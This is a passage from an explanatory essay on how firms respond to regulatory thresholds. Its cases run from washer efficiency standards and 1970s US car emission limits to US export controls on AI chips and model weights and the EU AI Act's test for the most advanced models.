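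A maker might then worry that earning the label would help regulators justify a tougher minimum. In this case, makers still had several reasons to earn it. The industry had agreed to the 2007 level and had six years to prepare. The agreement also provided for $60 million in tax credits for manufacturers that sold improved models before the 2004 deadline, a milder version of a "golden carrot".

### Did tighter standards make washers worse?

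Critics of appliance standards argue that makers cut costs or performance elsewhere to save energy. Brucal and Roberts tested this with American sales data from 2001 to 2011, covering about a third of all washers shipped. They separated changes in price from changes in quality by following the prices of individual models.

Suppose the average washer costs $600 in two different years, but each model sold in both years becomes 10% cheaper. Buyers could now get the old quality for $540. Since they still spend $600, they must be choosing better washers, and this counts as an 11% improvement in quality under the method. This measure of quality covers everything that buyers pay for, including lower energy bills, so it can rise even if washers clean less well.

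Around the dates when the federal minimum changed, quality-adjusted washer prices fell 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points a month faster than those of the comparison appliances. Each period lasted a year, so the difference adds up to at least 13%. Quality also rose faster, by 0.6 to 1.0 points a month, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. These results are good evidence that the standards did not make washers more expensive, and weaker evidence that the standards improved quality.

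A weakness of the comparison is that refrigerator prices also fell unusually fast around the 2007 change, although neither the minimum nor the label requirement for refrigerators changed that year. Brucal and Roberts suggest that makers who had to redesign their washers may have updated their refrigerators at the same time. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the washer standard, but something else could have lowered both prices.

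The 2017 draft also estimates that the price of a washer of constant quality fell by $464 between 2002 and 2011. This seems too large, since the models in the data cost about $650 on average, which implies a fall of roughly 70%. A monthly index like this one multiplies each change by all the earlier ones, so small errors can build up over ten years. The published version, *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?* (Brucal and Roberts, 2019), uses revised indices that account for how buyers switch between old and new models. It still finds that prices fell while quality and consumer welfare rose, especially when standards became stricter.

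Brucal and Roberts attribute much of the price decline to makers introducing new models that competed with their own older ones. Competition between makers seems to have mattered less. The 2004 and 2007 deadlines forced many firms to replace products at about the same time, and a maker with a new washer to sell has a reason to discount the old one. Clearance sales may also explain part of the decline, because the federal rule banned only the manufacture of inefficient washers and shops could keep selling existing stock.

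Houde and Wekhof (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards*, studied the same market over the same years but separated energy efficiency from other kinds of quality. They also found that overall quality rose, mainly because washers became more efficient, but the other kinds of quality fell or stayed flat after the major change in the standard. An earlier version, *The Hidden Cost of Minimum Quality Standards* (Houde and Wekhof, 2025), links washers' reputation for hidden drawbacks to the 2004 requirement. Better efficiency in the new models soon made up for these losses.

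The two studies are mostly consistent. Brucal and Roberts measured the overall quality of washers, which rose, while Houde and Wekhof divided quality into parts, some of which can get worse even as overall quality rises. A household that does a lot of washing might gain from lower bills even if its new machine cleaned slightly less well, but one that washes clothes once a fortnight could lose.

Product tests also suggest some of the problems were temporary. In January 2008, Consumer Reports (2008) said some washers it had tested the previous year had performed poorly because manufacturers were struggling to meet new energy standards. Washers did better in its latest tests, and a $400 top-loader cleaned nearly as well as a $1,500 front-loader.

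Sales data and short tests show little about how long a machine lasts. If buyers don't expect a washer to break down early, its price won't reflect the cost of repairing it. In *Measuring Energy Efficiency*, Miller and Fraas (2020) found that the savings from washer and refrigerator standards were smaller than the Department of Energy had predicted. They argue that evaluations should include operating and repair costs. A full evaluation of the washer standards would therefore require tracking machines for years after they are sold.

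### What the leading firm stands to lose

A label and a minimum standard can both become stricter as products improve, but they affect the leading firm differently. A maker whose refrigerator earns a label can charge more for it straight away. If the EPA later tightens the label's requirement, the maker loses that premium but can keep selling the refrigerator. A stricter minimum standard may force it to stop making the model.

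In an invented example, a label adds $40 to the profit on each of 10,000 refrigerators a year, so releasing a better model now earns the maker $400,000 a year until the next revision. If the release brings that revision forward from four years away to three, the maker still earns $1.2 million from the label, compared with nothing if it holds the model back for all four years.

A mandatory minimum based on the best product offers no such reward. The maker earns only what buyers will pay for the better product, and releasing it can tighten the limit on everything else the maker sells, as with Japanese televisions. A label doesn't restrict the maker's other products, so its first effect is to encourage makers to improve products enough to meet the label's threshold. Its weakness is that they then have little reason to exceed the threshold until it changes.

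American minimum standards fall between the two. They can force products off the market, but officials set them by weighing costs and feasibility, not by copying the best model, so a firm is unlikely to change the result much by withholding one product. Firms have more to gain by arguing about what is practical. At an August 2004 meeting on new Energy Star requirements for washers, a representative of the appliance manufacturers' association questioned how well more efficient machines would perform and pointed out that consumers preferred top-loaders (Energy Star, 2004).

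## American car emission limits in the 1970s

American appliance makers could argue with officials about how strict a standard should be, but Congress set the limits for car pollution itself. In 1970 it ordered car makers to cut two pollutants by at least 90% by the 1975 model year. The EPA could postpone the limits by a year if the necessary technology wasn't available, but most of the evidence about that came from the car makers.

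A car on sale that met the limits would have undercut any claim that nobody could build one. Makers therefore had a reason to avoid selling such a car, or getting good test results with one, until the EPA had decided. In the 1960s, the government had already accused them of working together to hold back pollution controls.

### California and the first exhaust devices

In the 1960s, federal officials could set only emission limits that existing technology could meet, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The health secretary told Congress in 1967 that the technology had tended to "meander along" until regulation pulled it forward.

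California's rule depended even more directly on what firms had built. If the state's pollution board certified two exhaust-control devices in 1964, all 1966 models would have to meet its limits. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a volume of hearings and documents from the Senate Committee on Public Works, includes a Justice Department memorandum that describes how the carmakers responded.

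In March 1964 the carmakers' trade association announced its members would aim to comply starting with the 1967 models. Ford was preparing to comply one model year earlier, but an internal document recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". General Motors had described its own system in a 1962 engineering paper. The system still lacked a suitable pump, but a crash programme produced one within about six months in 1964.

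Chrysler had already fitted its Clean Air Package, a set of engine changes, to 1964 cars for Los Angeles County, and the county decided to buy Chryslers wherever possible. Ford's president complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". Chrysler still joined the other carmakers in calling for a delay until 1967.

In July 1964 a manager at the chemical company Du Pont wrote that if California certified Chrysler's package, Ford and General Motors probably couldn't hold out until 1967. In August the carmakers announced that their 1966 models would comply.

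The makers had also agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. According to the memorandum, this meant none of them had to fear that a competitor would develop a device that only it could make and that then became compulsory. The agreement also prevented any of them from raising its rivals' costs in this way. But the makers also had an innocent reason to cooperate. Time's *Autos* reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution controls.

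In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of delaying pollution controls since 1953. After eight months of negotiation, the parties published a proposed settlement on September 11, according to the court's opinion in vLex's *United States v. Automobile*. The final judgment followed on October 29. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), it barred the carmakers from sharing confidential pollution-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

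The makers admitted no wrongdoing. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed related suits by 22 states and others, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). Neither case produced a finding that the makers had conspired.

### A fixed limit with a movable date

The Clean Air Act amendments of December 31, 1970 no longer tied the limits to existing technology. In June 1971 the EPA translated the required cuts into numerical limits. From the 1975 model year, a car could emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles.

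A maker could ask the EPA to suspend the limits for one year. The EPA could agree only if the delay was essential to the public interest or public health, the makers had tried in good faith to comply, and the applicant had shown that effective technology wasn't available in time. A study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to be consistent with that conclusion.

These conditions gave carmakers conflicting incentives. A successful test weakened the case for postponing the limits, but a carmaker that made no serious effort could fail the good-faith condition. The safest course was to do enough research to show good faith without succeeding too early.

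*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) uses game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to analyse the carmakers' position. An invented example shows why a maker might keep quiet about a system that works. Suppose postponing the limits saves each of three makers $100 million, and one of them has a working system. If it demonstrates the system, it loses the $100 million saving but gains $40 million from being ahead of its competitors. It does better by keeping quiet, even without an agreement among the makers.

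If the maker expects a competitor to demonstrate a system anyway, it will lose the $100 million whatever it does, so it is better off going first and gaining the $40 million. Each maker will therefore hold back only while it trusts the others to do the same. A newcomer that sells few cars in the United States might save only $5 million from postponement, so it would gain by demonstrating its system whatever the others did.

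A maker could also hold back because it feared that the EPA would relax the rule later. The D.C. Circuit thought that if one of the three largest makers failed to meet the limits in 1974, officials would probably loosen them to suit it, because they would never shut down the industry. A competitor that had prepared for the original limits would then have more expensive cars that performed worse. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 1975 emission system would cost about $160 more per car than the 1973 version. On a million cars, the slower maker could avoid at least part of a $160 million cost.

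### From refusal to postponement

Volvo applied for a suspension on March 13, 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler soon followed. They said the technology wasn't available. EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus rejected all five applications on May 12.

The test results seemed to support the makers. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met both limits, and none had done so over 50,000 miles. The EPA instead predicted that the makers could comply, by taking a car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplying them by a factor for wear:

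emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended heavily on that factor. The EPA used about 0.8 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would predict 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit, and the Academy's would predict 0.75 grams, nearly twice the limit.

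On February 10, 1973, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. It held that unless the EPA could justify its prediction, the carmakers' test results were enough to show that the technology wasn't available. It also thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because a year's delay would increase pollution only modestly.

By the time the EPA held new hearings in March, the technology had improved. Six General Motors test cars had completed 50,000 miles, three within the limits and two close to them. The EPA now estimated that General Motors could certify at least 93% of its sales under the 1975 limits, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26% each, and Chrysler none. Two months earlier, the court had thought Ford was ahead of General Motors.

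On April 11, 1973, Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set temporary limits for 1975. The limits were stricter in California, where he wanted carmakers to start using catalytic converters, devices in the exhaust that break down pollutants.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 |
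| Temporary 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Temporary 1975 limit, other states | 1.5 | 15 |

Ruckelshaus considered a single national limit strict enough to force some use of catalytic converters. Under that limit, the makers with the worst technology might have needed converters on every car, while the leaders needed few or none. He instead made California, which accounted for about a tenth of American car sales, the testing ground, which gave every maker some experience of producing converters.

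### Honda breaks ranks

In December 1972, before the court ruled, Honda's new engine became the first to pass the 1975 standards, according to SlashGear's *What Made Honda's 1972 CVCC Engine Technology So Unique (For The Time)*. Honda then told the EPA that it no longer wanted a postponement, Time's *AUTOS* reported. Honda sold its small car, the Civic, only in Japan at the time, so it had much less to gain from a delay than the American makers did.

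The engine, called the CVCC, first ignited a small amount of rich fuel mixture, which then ignited a leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder. It produced less pollution in the first place and didn't need a catalytic converter. But the engine was still more than a year from mass production when Honda unveiled it, and the cars Honda sent to the EPA were converted Nissans, according to Japanese Nostalgic Car's *50 YEAR CLUB*.

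American makers could still argue that the engine would work only in small cars. Honda converted a Chevrolet Vega, which met the limits and used less fuel, and then began converting full-size Chevrolets. Around the time of the April decision, Honda announced that one of these conversions had succeeded, though the EPA hadn't yet checked the claim. A Honda-converted Impala later met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits in an EPA test, according to the enthusiast site Curbside Classic.

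Honda's success didn't prevent the postponement. Ruckelshaus agreed that the engine seemed superior, but estimated that other makers would need well over five years to adapt their factories to it. Ford said a complete change would take ten years. General Motors was negotiating with Honda but didn't yet know exactly how the engine worked.

Ruckelshaus had to decide whether the industry could build about ten million new cars in 1975, enough to meet basic demand. Honda had shown that a clean car was possible, but it could supply only a small part of that demand. He expected Honda to have more influence once strict limits took effect, because competition would then push other carmakers to adopt its engine.

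### Ten million new parts

Carmakers had good reasons to worry about catalytic converters. Neither they nor their suppliers had much experience mass-producing the kind they needed. The National Academies reported that, for some carmakers, the latest fleet tests were the first extensive trials of a complete system with the best catalysts available. A fault that is easy to fix in a few test cars could stop production across the country if it appeared in every new car.

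Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from car makers, who wanted a delay. But two suppliers of catalysts or catalyst parts also warned of production problems, one of them very strongly. Suppliers would have gained business from earlier use of converters, so their warnings were better evidence than the car makers'.

Other claims by the makers were less convincing. Chrysler said up to 40% of catalysts had failed in some of its tests. The EPA found that makers often counted any physical damage as a failure, even when the catalyst still worked. Some melted catalysts still removed more than 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide.

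Carmakers also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back on emission controls, since cleaner exhaust mainly benefits people other than the buyer. Johnson reports in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that in 1970 the president of the automotive engineers' society called regulation necessary because individual buyers wouldn't choose to pay more for cleaner cars. A maker that added costly controls before its competitors would have lost money even if its decision had no effect on future limits.

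The disputes continued after the new equipment went on sale. President Gerald Ford ordered a review after learning of possible health hazards from devices first used on 1975 cars, according to the Ford Presidential Library. A successful test in 1973 could not have revealed every problem that might appear once millions of people drove the cars. A draft bill in the library's *Clean Air Act Amendments (2)* would have kept the 1975–76 limits through the 1981 model year.

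### How much the documents prove

The strongest evidence of deliberate delay comes from California in 1964. The Ford document shows the company preparing for 1966 and recommends giving a later date in public. This evidence is more direct than the sales data used in the study of Japanese televisions. But Ford may have been preparing for 1966 only as a precaution, in case California forced it to comply. The memorandum also presents the government's side, using documents that government lawyers selected.

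The best-documented questions about 1973 concern Chrysler, which spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as Ford and General Motors did. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products to supply its catalysts, although it had never tested that company's version of the chosen type in a car. All its durability tests of that type had used Engelhard catalysts, with results close to the 1975 limits.

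Engelhard had told the EPA in 1972 that the technology would work, and its representative testified that this statement had influenced Chrysler's decision not to buy from it. If so, Chrysler had punished a supplier for weakening the case for postponement. Ruckelshaus found Engelhard's account of a disputed meeting more probable than Chrysler's, but couldn't determine whether resentment had affected the choice. He concluded that price, which differed by about $5 per car, was a dominant influence.

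Ruckelshaus accepted "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had acted in good faith. He explained that finding otherwise could force the company to close in 1975, with severe effects on its workers and suppliers. The good-faith condition was a weak check on the largest carmakers because enforcing it could do more damage than granting a delay.

General Motors' request for a postponement is also hard to interpret. The EPA thought the company could certify nearly all its sales, so it may not have needed the extra time. But certification required only a limited number of prototypes to pass, and General Motors was mainly worried about mass production. It also supported introducing converters in California in 1975. None of this shows that the company concealed a production-ready system.

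### When one firm's product is enough

A single firm that shows a limit can be met can end an industry's collective restraint, but its influence depends on how the rule uses that evidence. California needed only two certified devices to make its limits compulsory for everyone. Once certification looked likely, makers couldn't protect the 1967 date simply by keeping their own systems off the market. Under the federal law, the test was whether the whole industry could comply in time, so the request for another year could succeed even if Honda discredited the claim that nobody could build a clean car.

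## Export limits on AI chips and model weights

American export rules require a licence to sell AI chips to China if the chips perform above a set limit, whereas the car rules of the 1970s blocked sales of cars that were too dirty. The chip limits are coverage thresholds, so a maker whose chip is slightly over the limit can avoid the licence requirement by reducing the chip's performance.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has done this openly and lawfully. It changed its chips for China after the first rule in 2022 and again after officials rewrote the rule in 2023, each time reducing whatever the current rule measured.

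### The limits of October 2022

The Commerce Department's export-control agency set the first limits in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wanted to stop China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting most memory chips.
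- It scored 4,800 or more for processing power. The score multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The bureau used the highest speeds listed in the maker's manuals and brochures. It would normally refuse a licence to export such a chip to China.

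The licence requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by reducing either figure. The table compares Nvidia's standard chips with its versions for China, using rounded figures from the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | What Nvidia cut | What it kept |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | | |
| A800, for China | 4,990 | 400 | Link speed | Processing |
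| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | | |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 400 | Link speed | Processing |
| H20, for China | 2,370 | 900 | Processing | Link speed |

Officials probably set the limits with the A100 in mind, since its link speed was exactly at the 600 GB/s limit and its processing score was about 4% over the limit. Even so, the limits were fixed numbers that would not change automatically as chips improved.

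For the H100, cutting link speed was a much smaller sacrifice than cutting processing power. To get the chip's processing score below 4,800, Nvidia would have had to cut its processing power by about 70%. Slower links delay the training of large models, because thousands of chips have to share their results as they work, but good software can recover some of the lost time. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, claimed that Nvidia's engineers had helped the Chinese company DeepSeek do this with H800 chips, MeriTalk reported. Moolenaar, a critic of chip sales to China, based the claim on documents given to his committee.

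Nvidia's motive is easier to identify than that of Japanese carmakers whose cars sit just past a weight boundary, because no customer prefers slow links. Nvidia sold the same basic chip with fast links in most countries and slow ones in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes link speed as the parameter Nvidia designed its chips for China around.

This is strong evidence that an AI chip maker will redesign a product around a notch. It isn't evidence of ratcheting down, because Nvidia kept selling its best chips elsewhere and had no reason to think withholding them would loosen the limit.

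### Why officials rewrote the rule

In October 2023 the bureau dropped link speed as a test. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It renamed the processing score *total processing performance*, and a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 needed one.

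Removing link speed meant a maker might replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the bureau added a measure called *performance density* to prevent this. This measure is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres.

Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres, so its density is 6. If its maker splits the design into three chips, each with a score of 1,600 and a third of the area, the density of each is still 6. The 2023 rule restricted data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would still need a licence.

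The bureau also created a middle band for less powerful data-centre chips. It covered chips scoring from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A maker had to notify the government before selling one to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this band as a "grey zone" whose chips might face further restrictions later. The band made the main notch less sharp, since a chip scoring just below 4,800 could still require notification.

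But the band's lower edge was another notch. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, roughly 1% below the 2,400 line. If it had the same area as the H100, its density was about 2.9, also below the 3.2 line. Nvidia raised the link speed back to 900 because the rule no longer limited it.

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training but still good at running trained models. Running them depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which neither version of the rule had limited. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* calls the H20 a "cost-effective and powerful" chip for this purpose.

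Nvidia's redesigns were one reason for the 2023 changes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also cited public comments and recent advances in technology. The earlier rule had drawn 43 relevant comments on 78 topics, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees extensively about the new limits. Companies could therefore influence the limits by giving advice as well as by designing chips.

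The H20 stayed below the published limits, but RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that the government required a licence for it anyway in April 2025, and that Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls. By July the company had assurances that officials would grant the licences. A maker that designs a chip to fit just under a limit may keep a large market, but it risks a large loss if officials decide that the chip defeats the purpose of the rule.

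### A limit set just above Chinese chips

When the government allowed H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. Moolenaar thought the chip should be compared with what Chinese companies could make themselves, because even America's fourth-best chip would help them a great deal if their own were much worse.

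In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) proposed a *rolling technical threshold*. American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the most advanced chip China could make for itself "at a commercially relevant scale". The threshold would be based on processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory speed. If a chip had to meet all four limits, a maker couldn't comply by cutting only one, as Nvidia did with the A800.

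Each year American intelligence agencies would assess what Chinese makers could produce, and the bureau would reset the threshold. The letter doesn't define a "marginal" improvement. If it were 10% and the best Chinese chip scored 6,000, American companies could sell chips that scored up to 6,600. If a new Chinese chip then scored 9,000, the limit would rise to 9,900.

This is a market-indexed limit, but the firm that sets it isn't the one that has to obey it. Japan's best television set a minimum for every maker, including its own. Here Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would set a maximum for Nvidia. The companies affected would therefore want the assessment to come out differently:

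| Who | Assessment that helps them | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and other American chip makers | High | They could sell better chips in China |
| American AI developers and cloud companies | Low | Their Chinese competitors would have weaker chips |
| Huawei | Low for the rule, high for its own sales | A low limit keeps better American chips out, but customers want to hear that its chips are good |
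| Chinese AI developers | High | They could buy better American chips |

In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that Chinese chip makers could "disrupt the structure of the global AI industry over the long term", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. This may well be true, and a company should warn investors about its competitors, but under a rolling threshold the warning would also be an argument for a higher limit.

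The committee, which wants a tight limit, describes Chinese chips as weak. In its August letter, it cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying about 14 million. According to a December letter described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), Huawei's flagship chip appears to have come from Taiwan and South Korea. If so, officials would have to exclude that chip when deciding what China can make for itself, and the threshold would fall.

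Huawei would have some reason to keep a better chip off the market, or to make only a few, because the limit on Nvidia's chips would then stay lower. The leader in the two-firm appliance model had a similar motive. But Huawei would lose sales in the meantime, and Chinese developers already short of good chips would lack the better one.

The Chinese government, by contrast, can refuse imports. If an exaggerated assessment raised the limit, the government could still keep out the better American chips or let in only as many as it wanted. It would therefore have little to lose from a high limit, although claims of rapid progress might lead Washington to restrict the machines that China uses to make chips.

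The annual intelligence assessment gives some protection against these incentives, since analysts don't have to accept a company's claims. They can detect exaggeration more easily than concealment, because they can test a chip that Huawei sells but may not know about one it has kept in the laboratory.

The proposal would also cap China's total AI computing power, from its own chips and imported ones together, at 10% of America's. If America had 1,000 units, China could have 100. If Chinese factories supplied 30 of those, American companies could sell the other 70, but they could sell only 40 if assessors thought the factories supplied 60.

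The quantity limit would reduce Nvidia's incentive to exaggerate China's chipmaking ability. Nvidia would benefit if the assessors thought Chinese chips were good, because it could then sell better ones, but not if they thought China was making a lot of them. It couldn't easily argue the first without implying the second, since a Chinese chip would count towards the quality limit only if China could make it at commercial scale.

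Existing rules already allow case-by-case review of some exports for supercomputers and chip factories when an unrestricted foreign product does the same job. The committee would turn this comparison with foreign products into a numerical limit for all AI chip sales to China. The Commerce Department chose different limits when it changed its policy in January 2026.

### Selling chips a generation behind

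In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell family, but its processing score was more than six times the H20's. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips while America kept its lead.

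If the government always allowed China to buy chips one generation behind the best, Nvidia would largely control the limit. Every time it launched a new generation, it could sell the previous one to China. That would give it a reason to launch sooner, whereas Japan's television makers had a reason to wait. Nvidia might also be tempted to call a modest improvement a new generation.

The actual rule uses fixed numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, lets officials consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have main-memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

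The MI325X, a chip made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, scores about 20,900, just under the new limit. It was already on sale, and the rule names it as an example of the chips that officials wanted to allow. Officials seem to have set the limit to allow the chip, so its score isn't evidence that AMD designed it to stay under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

Officials also made it harder to design new chips to fall just under the limit. The policy applies only to chips already commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The maker must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. In 2022 the bureau relied on the maker's own published figures.

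One condition does depend on the market. A maker's shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s to those customers, it can ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The limit could give Nvidia a reason to discount an older chip for American buyers, since selling more to them would let it export more. However, it must also show that exports won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them.

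Because the limits are fixed numbers, the chips China is allowed to buy fall further behind as Nvidia improves its best ones. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind the leading Rubin family, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had asked for permission to sell chips from the generation in between, Blackwell, in China, but the administration never agreed, so Rubin's arrival hasn't made Blackwell available there.

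Sales of the H200 depended as much on Beijing as on Washington. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter ending October 25.

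On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. As of late 2026, American policy still allows the sales, but Nvidia's forecasts don't include any.

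Chinese companies had been able to get around limits on individual chips by renting time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The bureau also acted against this in November 2026, with a rule that requires suppliers to have a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

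This threshold applies to the combined score of all the covered chips, including those in data centres that work together. Replacing each restricted chip with two that are half as powerful wouldn't reduce the total, as long as the rule still covered the weaker chips.

### Model weights and the best open model

Export rules can also apply to a trained AI model's *weights*, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers. Developers of *open-weight* models publish them for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them private.

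In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed worldwide controls on chips and weights. The rule sorted countries into three groups for its chip limits, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to wartime rationing. For weights, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

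The exemption for weaker closed models made sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But it made the control depend on what other developers published. If officials judged power by training compute and the best open model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would need a licence. If another developer then published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶, the closed model would become exempt without any change to it.

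The developer of that open model could be anywhere, so a Chinese company could loosen American controls on American companies by publishing a better model. But foreign users would by then have access to a model more powerful than the newly exempt ones.

This also means a developer would rarely have reason to publish a model's weights just to loosen the rule. To exempt a closed model, it would have to give away a stronger one, and few customers would then pay for the closed model. Developers publish weights for other reasons, such as attracting users to their other products, and any loosening of the control would probably have been a side effect.

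The comparison itself would have been easier to influence. One model may be better at mathematics and another at finding security flaws, so the choice of tests can decide which counts as more powerful. The developer of a closed model would gain if officials used tests on which open models did well. If those tests missed a dangerous ability that only the closed model had, the exemption would allow the export of a model the control was meant to restrict.

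The reference point would also have been hard to lower. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take back every copy, so the best open model can only stay the same or improve. The committee's rolling threshold for chips, by contrast, could fall if intelligence agencies decided they had overestimated Chinese factories.

Developers never had to respond to the rule. Most of its requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 as part of the new rule on remote access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). There is therefore no evidence of how developers would have behaved under the open-weight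 exemption, whereas the chip limits led to three redesigned products that can be compared with the originals.

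## The European Union's test of the most advanced AI models

The European Union's AI Act also compares AI models with one another and, unlike the withdrawn American rule on model weights, is in force. It places extra duties on developers whose models match the most advanced ones. A major release can change which models those are, so one developer's progress can affect whether another has the extra duties.

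Alongside this comparison, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced, unless the developer can show otherwise. As training runs grow, more models exceed that threshold without matching the most advanced ones, so the comparison is likely to matter more.

### How a model is classified

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the Act as revised in July 2026. The rules apply to *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if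 its training took 10²⁴ operations.

A general-purpose model has *high-impact capabilities* if its capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act calls such a model a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, has the extra duties.

Read literally, this definition covers very few models, and only one if that model is ahead of all the others. It covers more if "the most advanced models" are a group, but the Act doesn't specify the group's size. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the phrase is deliberately broad because its meaning should change over time, and the Commission has wide discretion in applying it.

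Because of the 10²⁵ figure, officials don't have to make this comparison for every model. But staying below that figure doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid the extra duties. The world's most capable model would meet the definition even if it were built with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. An annex lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data and compute, its results on capability tests, and how many people use it. According to a European Commission help page, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

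Under the annex, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A company with 9,900 such users would have a slight reason to stop adding more, but market impact is only one of the criteria, so turning customers away would be a poor way to avoid designation.

### Contesting the classification

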